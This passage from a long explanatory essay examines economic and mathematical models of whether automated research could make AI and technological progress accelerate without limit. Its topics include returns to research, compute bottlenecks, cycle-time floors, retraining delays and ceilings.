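The value of r also depends on how A is measured. Using the square root of density instead of density would halve the growth rate and lower r to about 2.5. The threshold of 1 therefore has its usual meaning only if doubling A doubles the amount of research the technology can do. Transistor density may not meet this requirement, since twice as many transistors do not necessarily do twice as much design work. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software lie on both sides of 1, but it cautions that some have the same problem. One, for instance,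 measures how little data a system needs to learn, which does not indicate how many copies of it a computer can run.

### How far to trust the estimates

Dividing the growth of A by the growth of research effort estimates r only crudely, because it assumes that research caused all of the progress without much delay. Suppose chip density rose partly because factories gained experience by making more chips. Then extra researchers contributed less than the ratio suggests, and the true r is below 5. Progress might also cause research effort to rise, since a successful industry has more money to spend on research.

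Measured research productivity also depends on whose effort is counted. The blog Nintil discusses whether research on Moore's law should include suppliers such as ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, and which of the many semiconductor firms to include. Bloom and colleagues tried several combinations, and research productivity fell especially steeply in those dominated by Intel. Nintil therefore suggests that Intel may have become worse at finding ideas, rather than ideas becoming harder to find.

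The published result does not rest on Intel alone, and Nintil acknowledges that it lies around the middle of the alternatives. Only an enormous error in the count of research effort would move r across the threshold. If effort rose 36-fold instead of 18-fold, r would be about 4, and if it rose only ninefold, r would be nearly 7. For r to fall to 1, effort would have had to grow as fast as chip density, which rose more than a million-fold.

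Others object to the measure of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, asks why constant percentage growth should be the standard for whether ideas are getting harder to find. If progress is measured instead by the number of transistors added per chip each year, chip research became vastly easier, because each researcher was adding tens of thousands of times as many in the early 2010s as in the early 1970s.

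Whether progress is measured in percentages or absolute units matters less for crops and the whole economy. β is well above 1 in both, so each researcher's contribution has fallen even in absolute units. Percentage growth is also the right standard for judging whether progress will run away.

Official statistics may also miss some of the economy's progress, especially new products and improvements in quality. If productivity grew faster than measured, r would be higher. But to raise r from 0.32 to 1, true growth would have to be about three times the measured rate for decades, which seems too large a gap for measurement error alone to explain.

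A more serious objection is that ideas may run out in old fields while new fields open. Engineers who studied only steam engines would have found it harder to come up with new ideas, even as others moved on to electric motors. If Bloom and colleagues had looked only at long-established products, they could have mistaken the ageing of those products for a general decline in research productivity. The economy-wide figures have a different weakness. As the number of products grows, each may need its own researchers, so total research effort could rise even if improving any single product became no harder.

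The paper therefore uses several kinds of evidence. The chip and crop studies follow the same product over time, so a growing variety of products cannot explain their results. The firm and economy-wide studies account for researchers moving to new fields, and they also show research productivity falling. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review from What's New Under the Sun, considers these results alongside evidence from other papers and reaches a broadly similar conclusion.

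The reply is convincing for the economy as a whole, where new fields have not been enough to stop the decline. It is less convincing for a single technology, whose β might fall if researchers discovered a fundamentally different way to improve it. For example, a β estimated from forty years of shrinking transistors may not apply to a new way of computing, which could start with many easy improvements still to find.

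## Bottlenecks and links between fields

A technology can pass the test r > 1 and still stop accelerating, because Jones's equation includes only research labour. Researchers also need experiments, equipment and materials, and better technology may not supply more of these. A bottleneck is an input that progress needs but the feedback loop doesn't increase.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and writing code and 10 spent waiting for an experiment to finish. (In medicine, the wait may be a clinical trial that lasts for years.) If a machine does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, which is 5.3 times as fast overall. If the machine is a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the experiment would still take 10 days, so the project can never go more than ten times as fast.

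This arithmetic assumes that extra thinking doesn't shorten the experiment. But researchers with more time to think might design a smaller experiment or find that they don't need one. How far a loop can run depends on how easily they can substitute thinking for experiments.

### How easily one input replaces another

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If a laboratory responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If it needs researchers and computers in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, σ is 0. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

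The usual formula for total research effort F is

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is the input that feedback multiplies (such as research labour), K is the scarce input, and a is K's weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^a L^(1−a). The 100-day project is the case where σ = 0.5, a = 0.1, and L and K are the speeds of its two parts.

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and F approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ) times K. The table shows total research effort when a is 0.1 and K stays at 1 while L grows from 1.

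| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | L grows 10-fold | L grows 100-fold | L grows a million-fold | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 3,670 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | 251,000 | none |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | 810,000 | none |

Any elasticity σ below 1 eventually stops a loop that depends on growing research labour, but growth may accelerate a great deal first. Suppose a technology supplies its own researchers, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so that r = 2, well above 1. With σ = 0.5, its growth rate peaks at 1.7 times the initial rate when A has grown ninefold, then declines towards zero. With σ = 0.8, the growth rate peaks at 7.7 times the initial rate, when A has grown about 6,600-fold. With σ = 1, A becomes infinite in finite time. An observer would find it hard to tell the last two cases apart during the first several doublings of A.

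There may also be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up discovery. In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^λ, whether there are ten of them or ten billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. The essay still treats a technological explosion as probable once machines do the research.

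### Automating research task by task

Machines usually take over research gradually, one task at a time. Aghion and colleagues, whose work first circulated in 2017, model research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. Every task is essential, so total output depends on the weakest links, which in this model are the tasks that people still do.

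Suppose machines take over part of the work and automation then stops. As machines become more plentiful, total research effort approaches a ceiling set by the number of human researchers. Technology reaches a higher level than it otherwise would have, but in the long run it grows no faster than before if β is above 0.

Suppose automation continues, and each year machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more of them. For example, if machines are plentiful, σ is 0.5, and machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, then the effective number of researchers grows by 4% a year. With returns to research of 0.5, technology would grow by 2% a year indefinitely without any growth in the human workforce. Growth would remain exponential even as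 the share of tasks done by machines approaches 100%.

The model becomes explosive only when machines do every task. People are then no longer a bottleneck, and if β is below 1, the level of technology becomes infinite in finite time. Automating the last 1% of tasks can therefore matter more than automating all the others.

Much depends on the assumption that σ is below 1. If it were above 1, research would not need people, and accumulating machines would be enough to produce explosive growth without any new automation. Aghion and colleagues therefore regard an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. Their argument is reasonable for research in general, since economies have accumulated machines for two centuries without explosive growth, but it is of little help in judging the elasticity between any particular pair of inputs.

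A related effect, which economists call Baumol's cost disease after William Baumol, appears in the economy as a whole. When productivity rises quickly in a sector such as farming or manufacturing, its prices fall, and its share of total spending tends to fall too. Spending shifts towards activities whose productivity is hard to raise, so these activities increasingly determine the overall growth rate. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do almost all the tasks in the economy, yet about two-thirds of income still goes to the people who do the rest.

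### Nordhaus's tests

If one input or product were starting to escape its bottlenecks, economic statistics should show it. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in US data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He asks whether information technology can substitute for everything else in the economy, which he calls "stuff". If it can, rapid progress in computing will eventually speed up the whole economy; otherwise, further progress in computing will eventually make almost no difference.

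He illustrates the first possibility with a simple model. The amount of labour is constant, the technology embodied in information capital (such as computers and software) improves by 10% a year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. The growth rate of output does not change dramatically for decades, but then it climbs steeply and becomes extremely high after about 70 years. Wage growth also soars, reaching 200% a year by year 80, although workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

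*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates here even though the rate of innovation never changes. The technology improves by an assumed 10% every year, and output accelerates because the economy gradually comes to consist of its fastest-improving part. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. This is not singular growth, because growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date.

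The model implies six changes that statisticians could observe as the economy approaches runaway acceleration. Nordhaus added a seventh test, which is whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found for the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods with falling relative prices | It shifted slightly away from them | Negative |
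| Productivity growth rises | It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted downwards | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The amount of capital per unit of output rises rapidly | It fell slowly | Negative |
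| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software, research and similar assets rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth rises | It fell from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test implies that it would take more than a century.

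Nordhaus calls this kind of projection primitive, and a straight line is poorly suited to dating a process that should accelerate. Capital's share may also have risen for reasons unrelated to computers, such as housing. The negative results are more informative because they show that no general acceleration was under way by the early 2010s. But they could not have revealed a feedback loop confined to a few research laboratories whose output was still too small to affect national statistics.

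Technology companies have objected that official figures miss much of the benefit of digital products. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77% of information technology, and any benefit to them shows up in what they produce. The rest amounts to about 2.5% of the economy. He calculates that if statisticians understated productivity growth in this part by 10 percentage points a year, measured growth in the whole economy would be only 0.025 points too low, but 2.5% of 10 points is actually 0.25 points. That error is noticeable next to productivity growth of 1.3%, but far too small to hide a rise toward 20%. Two of the tests, on capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital, largely avoid the problem because they don't depend on adjusting prices for quality.

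### Can researchers replace computing power?

The economy as a whole may be a poor guide to AI research, where the scarce input is probably computing power for experiments. If AI systems supplied unlimited research labour but the number of computers stayed the same, would progress keep accelerating?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive growth. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the labour loop counts only in proportion to labour's weight, so (1 − a)λ must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, the extra labour eventually stops helping, and growth is explosive only if β is negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as technology advances. Even a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly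 implausible.

They therefore tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year, but did not have data for every company in every year. For each observation, they compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of computing. If companies shift strongly towards computing when it gets cheaper relative to staff, the two inputs are good substitutes.

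Companies did shift strongly. In this first analysis σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, well above the threshold.

The second analysis assumes that researchers need to run experiments on models close in size to the most advanced ones, because an algorithm that works well in a small model may work badly in a large one. Whitfill and Wu give the example of algorithms that might suit GPT-2 but not the much larger GPT-4. On this view, the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is roughly its research computing divided by the computing needed to train its largest models. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make the computing used for experiments and for training more effective by the same proportion.

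With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The two answers differ because the price of the scarce input, relative to wages, fell by one measure and rose by the other. A unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a larger share of their money on computing, as they would if it could replace staff. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as these became more expensive, they presumably could not do without them.

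Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This matters most for the second analysis, because the assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first analysis has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the analysis described research correctly.

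The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. The latter figure is below 1, where the theory predicts that the loop will eventually stall, though they describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the question, because there are so few companies and because prices, wages and spending all influence one another.

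Small experiments might ease the computing bottleneck. If researchers can predict how a large model will behave from experiments a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. A fixed improvement of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the limit on research only once. To change those conditions, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments.

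### When fields speed each other up

Progress in one field can ease a bottleneck in another. AI software may need more computing power, which chip research can supply, and better software may in turn help engineers design chips. Two feedback loops that are too weak to cause runaway acceleration on their own can then cause it together.

As the previous section showed, keeping up the pace after a field's technology doubles takes 2^(1/r) times the research effort. Suppose that progress in software and in chips supplies the following shares of the increase each field needs. (The shares count doublings of effort, so if a field needs four times the effort and gets twice the effort, it has half of what it needs.)

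| Field | Supplied by a doubling of software | Supplied by a doubling of chips | Total when both double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 60% | 50% | 110% |
| Chip research | 90% | 20% | 110% |

Software on its own gets only 60% of the extra effort it needs, so its growth slows. Chips on their own get only 20%. But when both double, each field gets 110% of what it needs, and the next doubling comes sooner for both.

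The four percentages form a matrix. When growth rates are in certain proportions, the matrix multiplies them all by the same factor, called its dominant eigenvalue. In this example, equal growth rates stay equal and the factor is 1.1. Growth is explosive if the dominant eigenvalue is above 1, just as a single technology that supplies its own researchers runs away if r is above 1.

Davidson and colleagues, in NBER Working Paper 35155, derive a condition of this kind for a whole network of research fields. For two fields, neither of which can run away alone, it takes a simple form. If the fields supply shares u and v of their own needs, and shares x and y of each other's, growth is explosive when

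xy > (1 − u)(1 − v)

In the example, xy is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both links between the fields are necessary. If software did nothing for chip research, xy would be zero, however much chips helped software.

Suppose software supplies 50% of what chip research needs, instead of 90%. Then xy is 0.25, and growth slows. Software would still get 110% of what it needs if both fields doubled together, but chips would soon fall behind. When chips grow about two-thirds as fast as software, each field gets 94% of what it needs for its own rate of growth, so the dominant eigenvalue is 0.94.

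Barely passing the threshold may make little practical difference. If both fields in the original example have λ = 1 and β = 1 and start at 10% growth, they behave like a single technology with p = 1.1. In the model, their growth rate takes 50 years to double, and their technology levels become infinite after 100 years.

### Income and investment as part of the loop

Better technology also raises output, and a richer economy can buy more computers and pay more researchers. If this extra spending adds five percentage points to each of the four shares in the weaker version of the example, the eigenvalue rises from 0.94 to 1.04, and growth that would have slowed down accelerates instead. The effect is this large because the spending strengthens every link at once.

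Aghion and colleagues show how strong this economic loop can be when machines produce all goods, including more machines. If technology improves at a constant rate and no machines wear out, output grows at that rate plus an amount proportional to the level of technology. The growth rate therefore rises without limit, though it stays finite at every date. In their model, output becomes infinite by a finite date when machines also do all the research.

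With σ equal to 1, it doesn't even require full automation. Let m be the share of production tasks that machines do and n the share of research tasks, with a constant number of people doing the rest. If doubling the level of technology doubles what the same machines and workers can produce, growth is singular when

n > (1 − m)β

This is the two-field condition with the stock of machines as the second field. If machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and β is 0.5, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so the model produces runaway acceleration. (Jones has since marked the last step of the published proof as wrong and pointed to a correct one by Philip Trammell.) If the elasticity were even slightly below 1, the tasks still done by humans would eventually stop the acceleration.

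Davidson and colleagues combine the technological and economic loops in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, machines do all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The six years are the model's time to infinity, which has the limits described earlier, and they start only once machines can do all software research. They also depend on recent AI trends continuing at levels of technology far above any observed so far. In the simulation, however, small amounts of automation outside software can be enough for runaway acceleration when software research is fully automated.

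### Whether bottlenecks hold or widen

Economists who expect bottlenecks to keep limiting growth emphasise tasks that intelligence may not improve much. Aghion and colleagues consider a superintelligent machine that becomes almost infinitely productive at some tasks but not at others. If the remaining tasks are essential, output stays finite and may hardly grow. They point out that computers became about a hundred billion times as fast between the 1940s and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. Over the same period, power plants became only modestly more efficient, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further improvement.

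Diminishing returns would not disappear either. A machine may be able to absorb far more existing knowledge than any person, and so escape one reason research gets harder, but it would be looking for the same undiscovered ideas. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing, where a better fisherman doesn't change what is in the pond.

They also describe a bottleneck that comes from incentives. Suppose machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second. If new inventions replace old ones almost immediately, nobody can earn much from the human step, so firms stop paying for it and progress tapers off. This would apply less to government-funded research or to projects in which machines do both steps.

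Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. A scarce input can also become less important as technology improves. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between ENIAC, a 1940s computer, and a 2015 desktop. Although his tests were mostly negative, he concludes that physical resources need not, in theory, prevent accelerating growth.

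Some of the disagreement comes from what each model holds fixed. Whitfill and Wu ask what happens in the short run if algorithms improve while the stock of computers stays the same. Davidson and colleagues let other fields improve and let higher output pay for more research. A feedback loop confined to software could therefore stall because there are too few computers to run the necessary experiments, then resume once companies build more.

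The pace of automation matters just as much. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces only steady exponential growth. For growth to keep accelerating, that fraction must rise, or machines must eventually take over every essential task. The last tasks to be automated may well be the hardest, which would tend to lower the fraction. But if progress in AI also speeds up automation, the fraction could rise instead.

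## The time each cycle takes, and the limits to growth

Even if machines take over every task and no input runs short, each round of improvement takes time. The machines still have to design, manufacture and install a faster chip before it can help design the next one. The time one round takes is the cycle time, which Ord calls the generation time. The equations in the earlier sections leave it out, because in them every gain speeds up research immediately.

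### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which machines shorten their own doubling time. In the simplest version, as Ord retells it, computing speed doubles every two years until programs take over the research. Each doubling then makes the programs work twice as fast. If their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings are complete after 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

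On this schedule the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours and the twenty-first takes one minute. Someone would have to design, build and install a new generation of computers within that minute.

Solomonoff's original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), started from a doubling time of four years and included money. He assumed that the research community, human and artificial, grows in proportion to spending on machines multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. He also assumed that the growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the size of that community. Once the community is large, the speed at which it grows is roughly proportional to the square of its size, which is a power law with p = 2.

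If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, the community becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff expected his equations to fail as that date approached. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept introducing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He admitted that expecting undiscovered technologies to arrive on time was a matter of faith. He still thought the artificial community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

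In his model, ideas don't get harder to find. Adding the diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues measured for chips would only lengthen the four years in the simple version to about 4.7. Adding a minimum time for building a chip would matter much more.

Moravec found that machines could speed up much more slowly than in Solomonoff's model and still produce a singularity. Suppose every generation of computers takes the same amount of design work and the first takes two years. If the machines doing the nth design are n times as fast as the original ones, the designs take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. The total time grows without limit, although the first million generations take only about 29 years. If the machines are n² times as fast, infinitely many generations take a total of about 3.3 years.

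The threshold for a singularity is a speed-up very close to n. A speed-up of n^1.01 is enough, though the singularity takes about 200 years to arrive. A speed-up of n log n is slightly too slow. The exact threshold involves the same layers of logarithms as the blow-up condition.

### Progress in separate steps

In audio feedback, a microphone picks up a loudspeaker's sound and sends it back to the speaker at a higher volume. If the two are 30 metres apart, each trip takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the howl well enough, but Ord points out that the steps in AI development can last months or years.

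He therefore models progress one cycle at a time. Let Aₙ be the level of technology after n cycles, and let each cycle add an amount f(Aₙ) that depends on the level already reached. If every cycle takes the same time, singular growth is impossible whatever f is, because only a finite number of cycles can finish before a given date and each adds a finite amount.

The rule f(A) = A² shows how much difference this makes. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, a technology that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If the same rule applies once a year, the technology has only reached 2 by then, and it grows double-exponentially to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in year 5.

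The two results differ because the continuous equation compounds growth at every instant. The interval between compounding steps changes the final total only modestly under ordinary exponential growth, but under super-exponential growth it can determine whether that total is finite.

A fixed delay has the same effect in a continuous model. Suppose today's pace of progress depends on the level of technology one year ago. Progress during the coming year then depends only on levels already reached, which are finite, so A is still finite at the end of the year. The same reasoning applies to every later year.

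### Ord's theorem

Cycles may also get shorter as technology improves. Let Tₙ be the time the nth cycle takes, and assume that every cycle adds something to A. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The cycle times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... have a finite total.
- The gains in A from successive cycles add up to infinity.

He names the condition on time after the Greek philosopher Zeno, whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. He calls the condition on gains the boundlessness condition.

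If the cycle times add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A never exceeds its starting level plus that total, however many cycles finish. Singular growth therefore requires the cycle times to have a finite total and the gains to have an infinite one.

The two conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, A passes any given level after a finite number of cycles. Those cycles end before the total time is up, since the later cycles also take time. A therefore passes every finite level before a fixed date.

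A huge surplus on one condition can't make up for a narrow failure on the other. In one of Ord's two examples, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. These four cycles take just over two years. Yet growth is not singular, because the cycle times, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., have no finite total.

In the other example, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, while the total gain has no limit, so growth is singular. But A is only about 500 after a century, and all its growth beyond that happens in the last seven months.

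For practical purposes, the technology without a singularity is far more explosive. Ord's theorem gives the requirements for a mathematical singularity, but it is a poor guide to how much a technology will change within a decade.

Shrinking doubling times are not enough for a singularity either. If the rule f(A) = A² applies once a year, A doubles once in the first year. In the fifth year it doubles almost eleven times, or about once every five weeks on average. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but each cycle still takes a full year.

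### A floor on the cycle time

Suppose each cycle multiplies A by 1.5. The first cycle takes twelve months, and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before. If this continued forever, the cycle times would add up to five years, and A would become infinite at that point.

Now suppose that no cycle can take less than one month. The cycle time reaches this floor after twelve cycles, or about 4.7 years, when A has grown 130-fold. From then on, there are twelve cycles a year, so A grows by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, each year.

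| Time since the start | Level of A with a one-month floor | Level of A without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 years | 17 | 17 |
| 5 years | 657 | infinite |
| 6 years | 85,000 | – |
| 10 years | 24 trillion | – |

The two histories are identical for more than four and a half years. An analyst who fitted a curve to the first four years would have found steadily shrinking cycles and predicted a singularity a year later, but growth would have settled into an exponential with a doubling time of about 52 days, down from 20 months at the start.

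The exponential depends on each cycle bringing the same percentage gain. If each cycle added a fixed number of units, A would grow linearly once the cycles stopped shortening. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential despite the floor on cycle time. Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible.

### What sets the floor

The minimum length of a cycle depends on the steps that nobody can skip or shorten. If a twelve-month cycle includes one month of unavoidable waiting, faster researchers can shorten the cycle to one month at best.

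Feedback loops in AI differ greatly in length. One of Ord's examples, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the technique that prints the finest circuits onto chips), takes decades. Developing a better method for training a model's basic abilities takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take seconds.

An AI system could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times a day, but the model inside the scaffold would stay the same, and Ord expects the improvements to run out quickly. To go further, the system would need a better model, which requires a training run, and eventually better chips, which require new equipment and perhaps new factories. Physical experiments also limit how short a cycle can be in other fields, such as drug development, where a trial must last long enough for the drug's effects to appear.

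Because so much depends on cycle time, Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report it, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would show whether cycles were getting shorter, though not how short they could become.

### Whether retraining blocks acceleration

AI companies usually build a major new model by training it from scratch. In early 2025, this took about three months for the most advanced systems, and major releases came one to two years apart. If every generation requires a new training run, automating research might not speed up progress for long.

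Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining slows the acceleration but doesn't stop it. A company can use more efficient training methods to train a smarter model in the same time or an equally smart one in less time. If it uses part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, its training runs get shorter as research speeds up.

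The note estimates that, without retraining, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling is needed to halve the length of the training run. Acceleration then takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

Forethought's spreadsheet simulations show a larger effect. They start when AI systems have just taken over all AI research and measure how long the model takes to reach infinity.

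| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, if the first run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months |

In these simulations, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and roughly twice as long if it takes 30. These results differ from the 20% estimate mainly because training still takes 100 or 30 days when research becomes fully automated, whereas in the simpler analysis companies have already shortened it by then. Part of the slowdown also occurs because the version with retraining leaves only half of the computers for research.

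On these figures, Forethought considers a software intelligence explosion in under ten months unlikely if training still takes about three months at the start. Improvements that do not require retraining, such as better tools or more efficient use of an existing model, might make it faster.

Both calculations assume that companies can keep shortening training by spreading the work over more computers. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum, at which point singular growth would end. The two positions are compatible, since progress could accelerate through many generations before the minimum mattered. If the minimum were a week, training time could still fall a long way from three months.

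### Delays and the start of self-amplification

A delay also affects how easily anyone could tell that a feedback loop had become self-amplifying. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the start of self-amplification as a stability boundary. Suppose a small extra improvement puts an AI laboratory slightly ahead of its expected path. The process is stable if that lead shrinks over later development cycles, and self-amplifying if it grows.

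The outcome depends on a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (strength of feedback × share that gets through) / rate at which research gets harder

The strength of feedback is how much a better AI system could raise the productivity of later research. Only part of this gain is realized, because people must check the system's ideas, test them and build them into the next model. If the strength is 3, half of the gain is realized and research gets harder at a rate of 2, the reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75. The lead shrinks in this case because the number is below 1, and would grow if it were above 1.

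This condition is closely related to the earlier threshold for returns to research. If capability is the logarithm of A and nothing is lost on the way, the strength of feedback corresponds to λ and the rate of hardening to β, so the reproduction number is λ/β, or r.

The delay limits how fast amplification can happen, but it does not change whether the reproduction number is above 1. During each delay, a small lead can grow at most by a factor equal to the reproduction number. With a delay of six months and a reproduction number of 2, the lead could double every six months. With the same delay and a reproduction number of 1.06, doubling would take almost six years. Burtsev therefore warns that a laboratory just past the threshold might appear to be making ordinary progress.

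Fast progress can be equally misleading, because it may come from higher spending rather than self-amplification. In the model, adding researchers or computers speeds up both the feedback and the rate at which easy ideas run out, so the reproduction number doesn't change. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the feedback itself over several development cycles.

Burtsev's simulations also include a frontier that capability cannot pass. Research gets harder without limit as capability approaches the frontier, so the reproduction number eventually falls below 1 and self-amplification ends. He places artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability across many tasks, halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80% of the way. All the simulations use a six-month delay.

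| Strength of feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to general intelligence | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Feedback can bring superintelligence earlier even when it never becomes self-amplifying. With a feedback strength of 0.5, the reproduction number stays far below 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than without feedback. In the strongest case, the time between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, although the frontier hasn't moved.

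These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24 years in the first row to match expert surveys with a median date around 2050, the positions of the milestones are arbitrary, and no one has directly measured the strength of feedback or how quickly research gets harder. The simulations are more useful for showing that a brief self-amplifying period can have a lasting effect, because the technological gains remain after it ends.

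They also assume that data centres and power supplies can keep up. If these grow too slowly, software may advance faster than companies can deploy it. Burtsev treats this as a separate limit that can delay a capable system even while the reproduction number stays the same.

### Ceilings

A ceiling is a level that a technology cannot pass. It differs from the diminishing returns in Jones's equation, which make each doubling take longer but never stop A from growing. Ord attributes this endless growth to the equation's simple power-law form, since a more flexible equation can easily level off.

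For AI, he distinguishes several possible limits. The highest is on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and it could not predict every chaotic system. Physical resources may set a lower limit, because the Solar System has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow.

Technology may stop improving at even lower levels. The best possible silicon chip could fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network could make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data could also run out in subjects where people have written little down, such as practical skills that are hard to put into words. An AI system might lack an ability it needs to improve its successor, which would stop the process early.

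The usual model of a ceiling is the logistic equation

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The growth rate then declines, and A levels off in an S-curve. Suppose K is a million times the starting level, which is about 20 doublings away. After 16 doublings, A is still below 7% of K, and its growth rate has fallen by less than 7%. Measurements from most of the climb would give little warning of the ceiling.

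*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) argues that accelerating growth always ends, because returns to research eventually fall below 1 near a physical limit.

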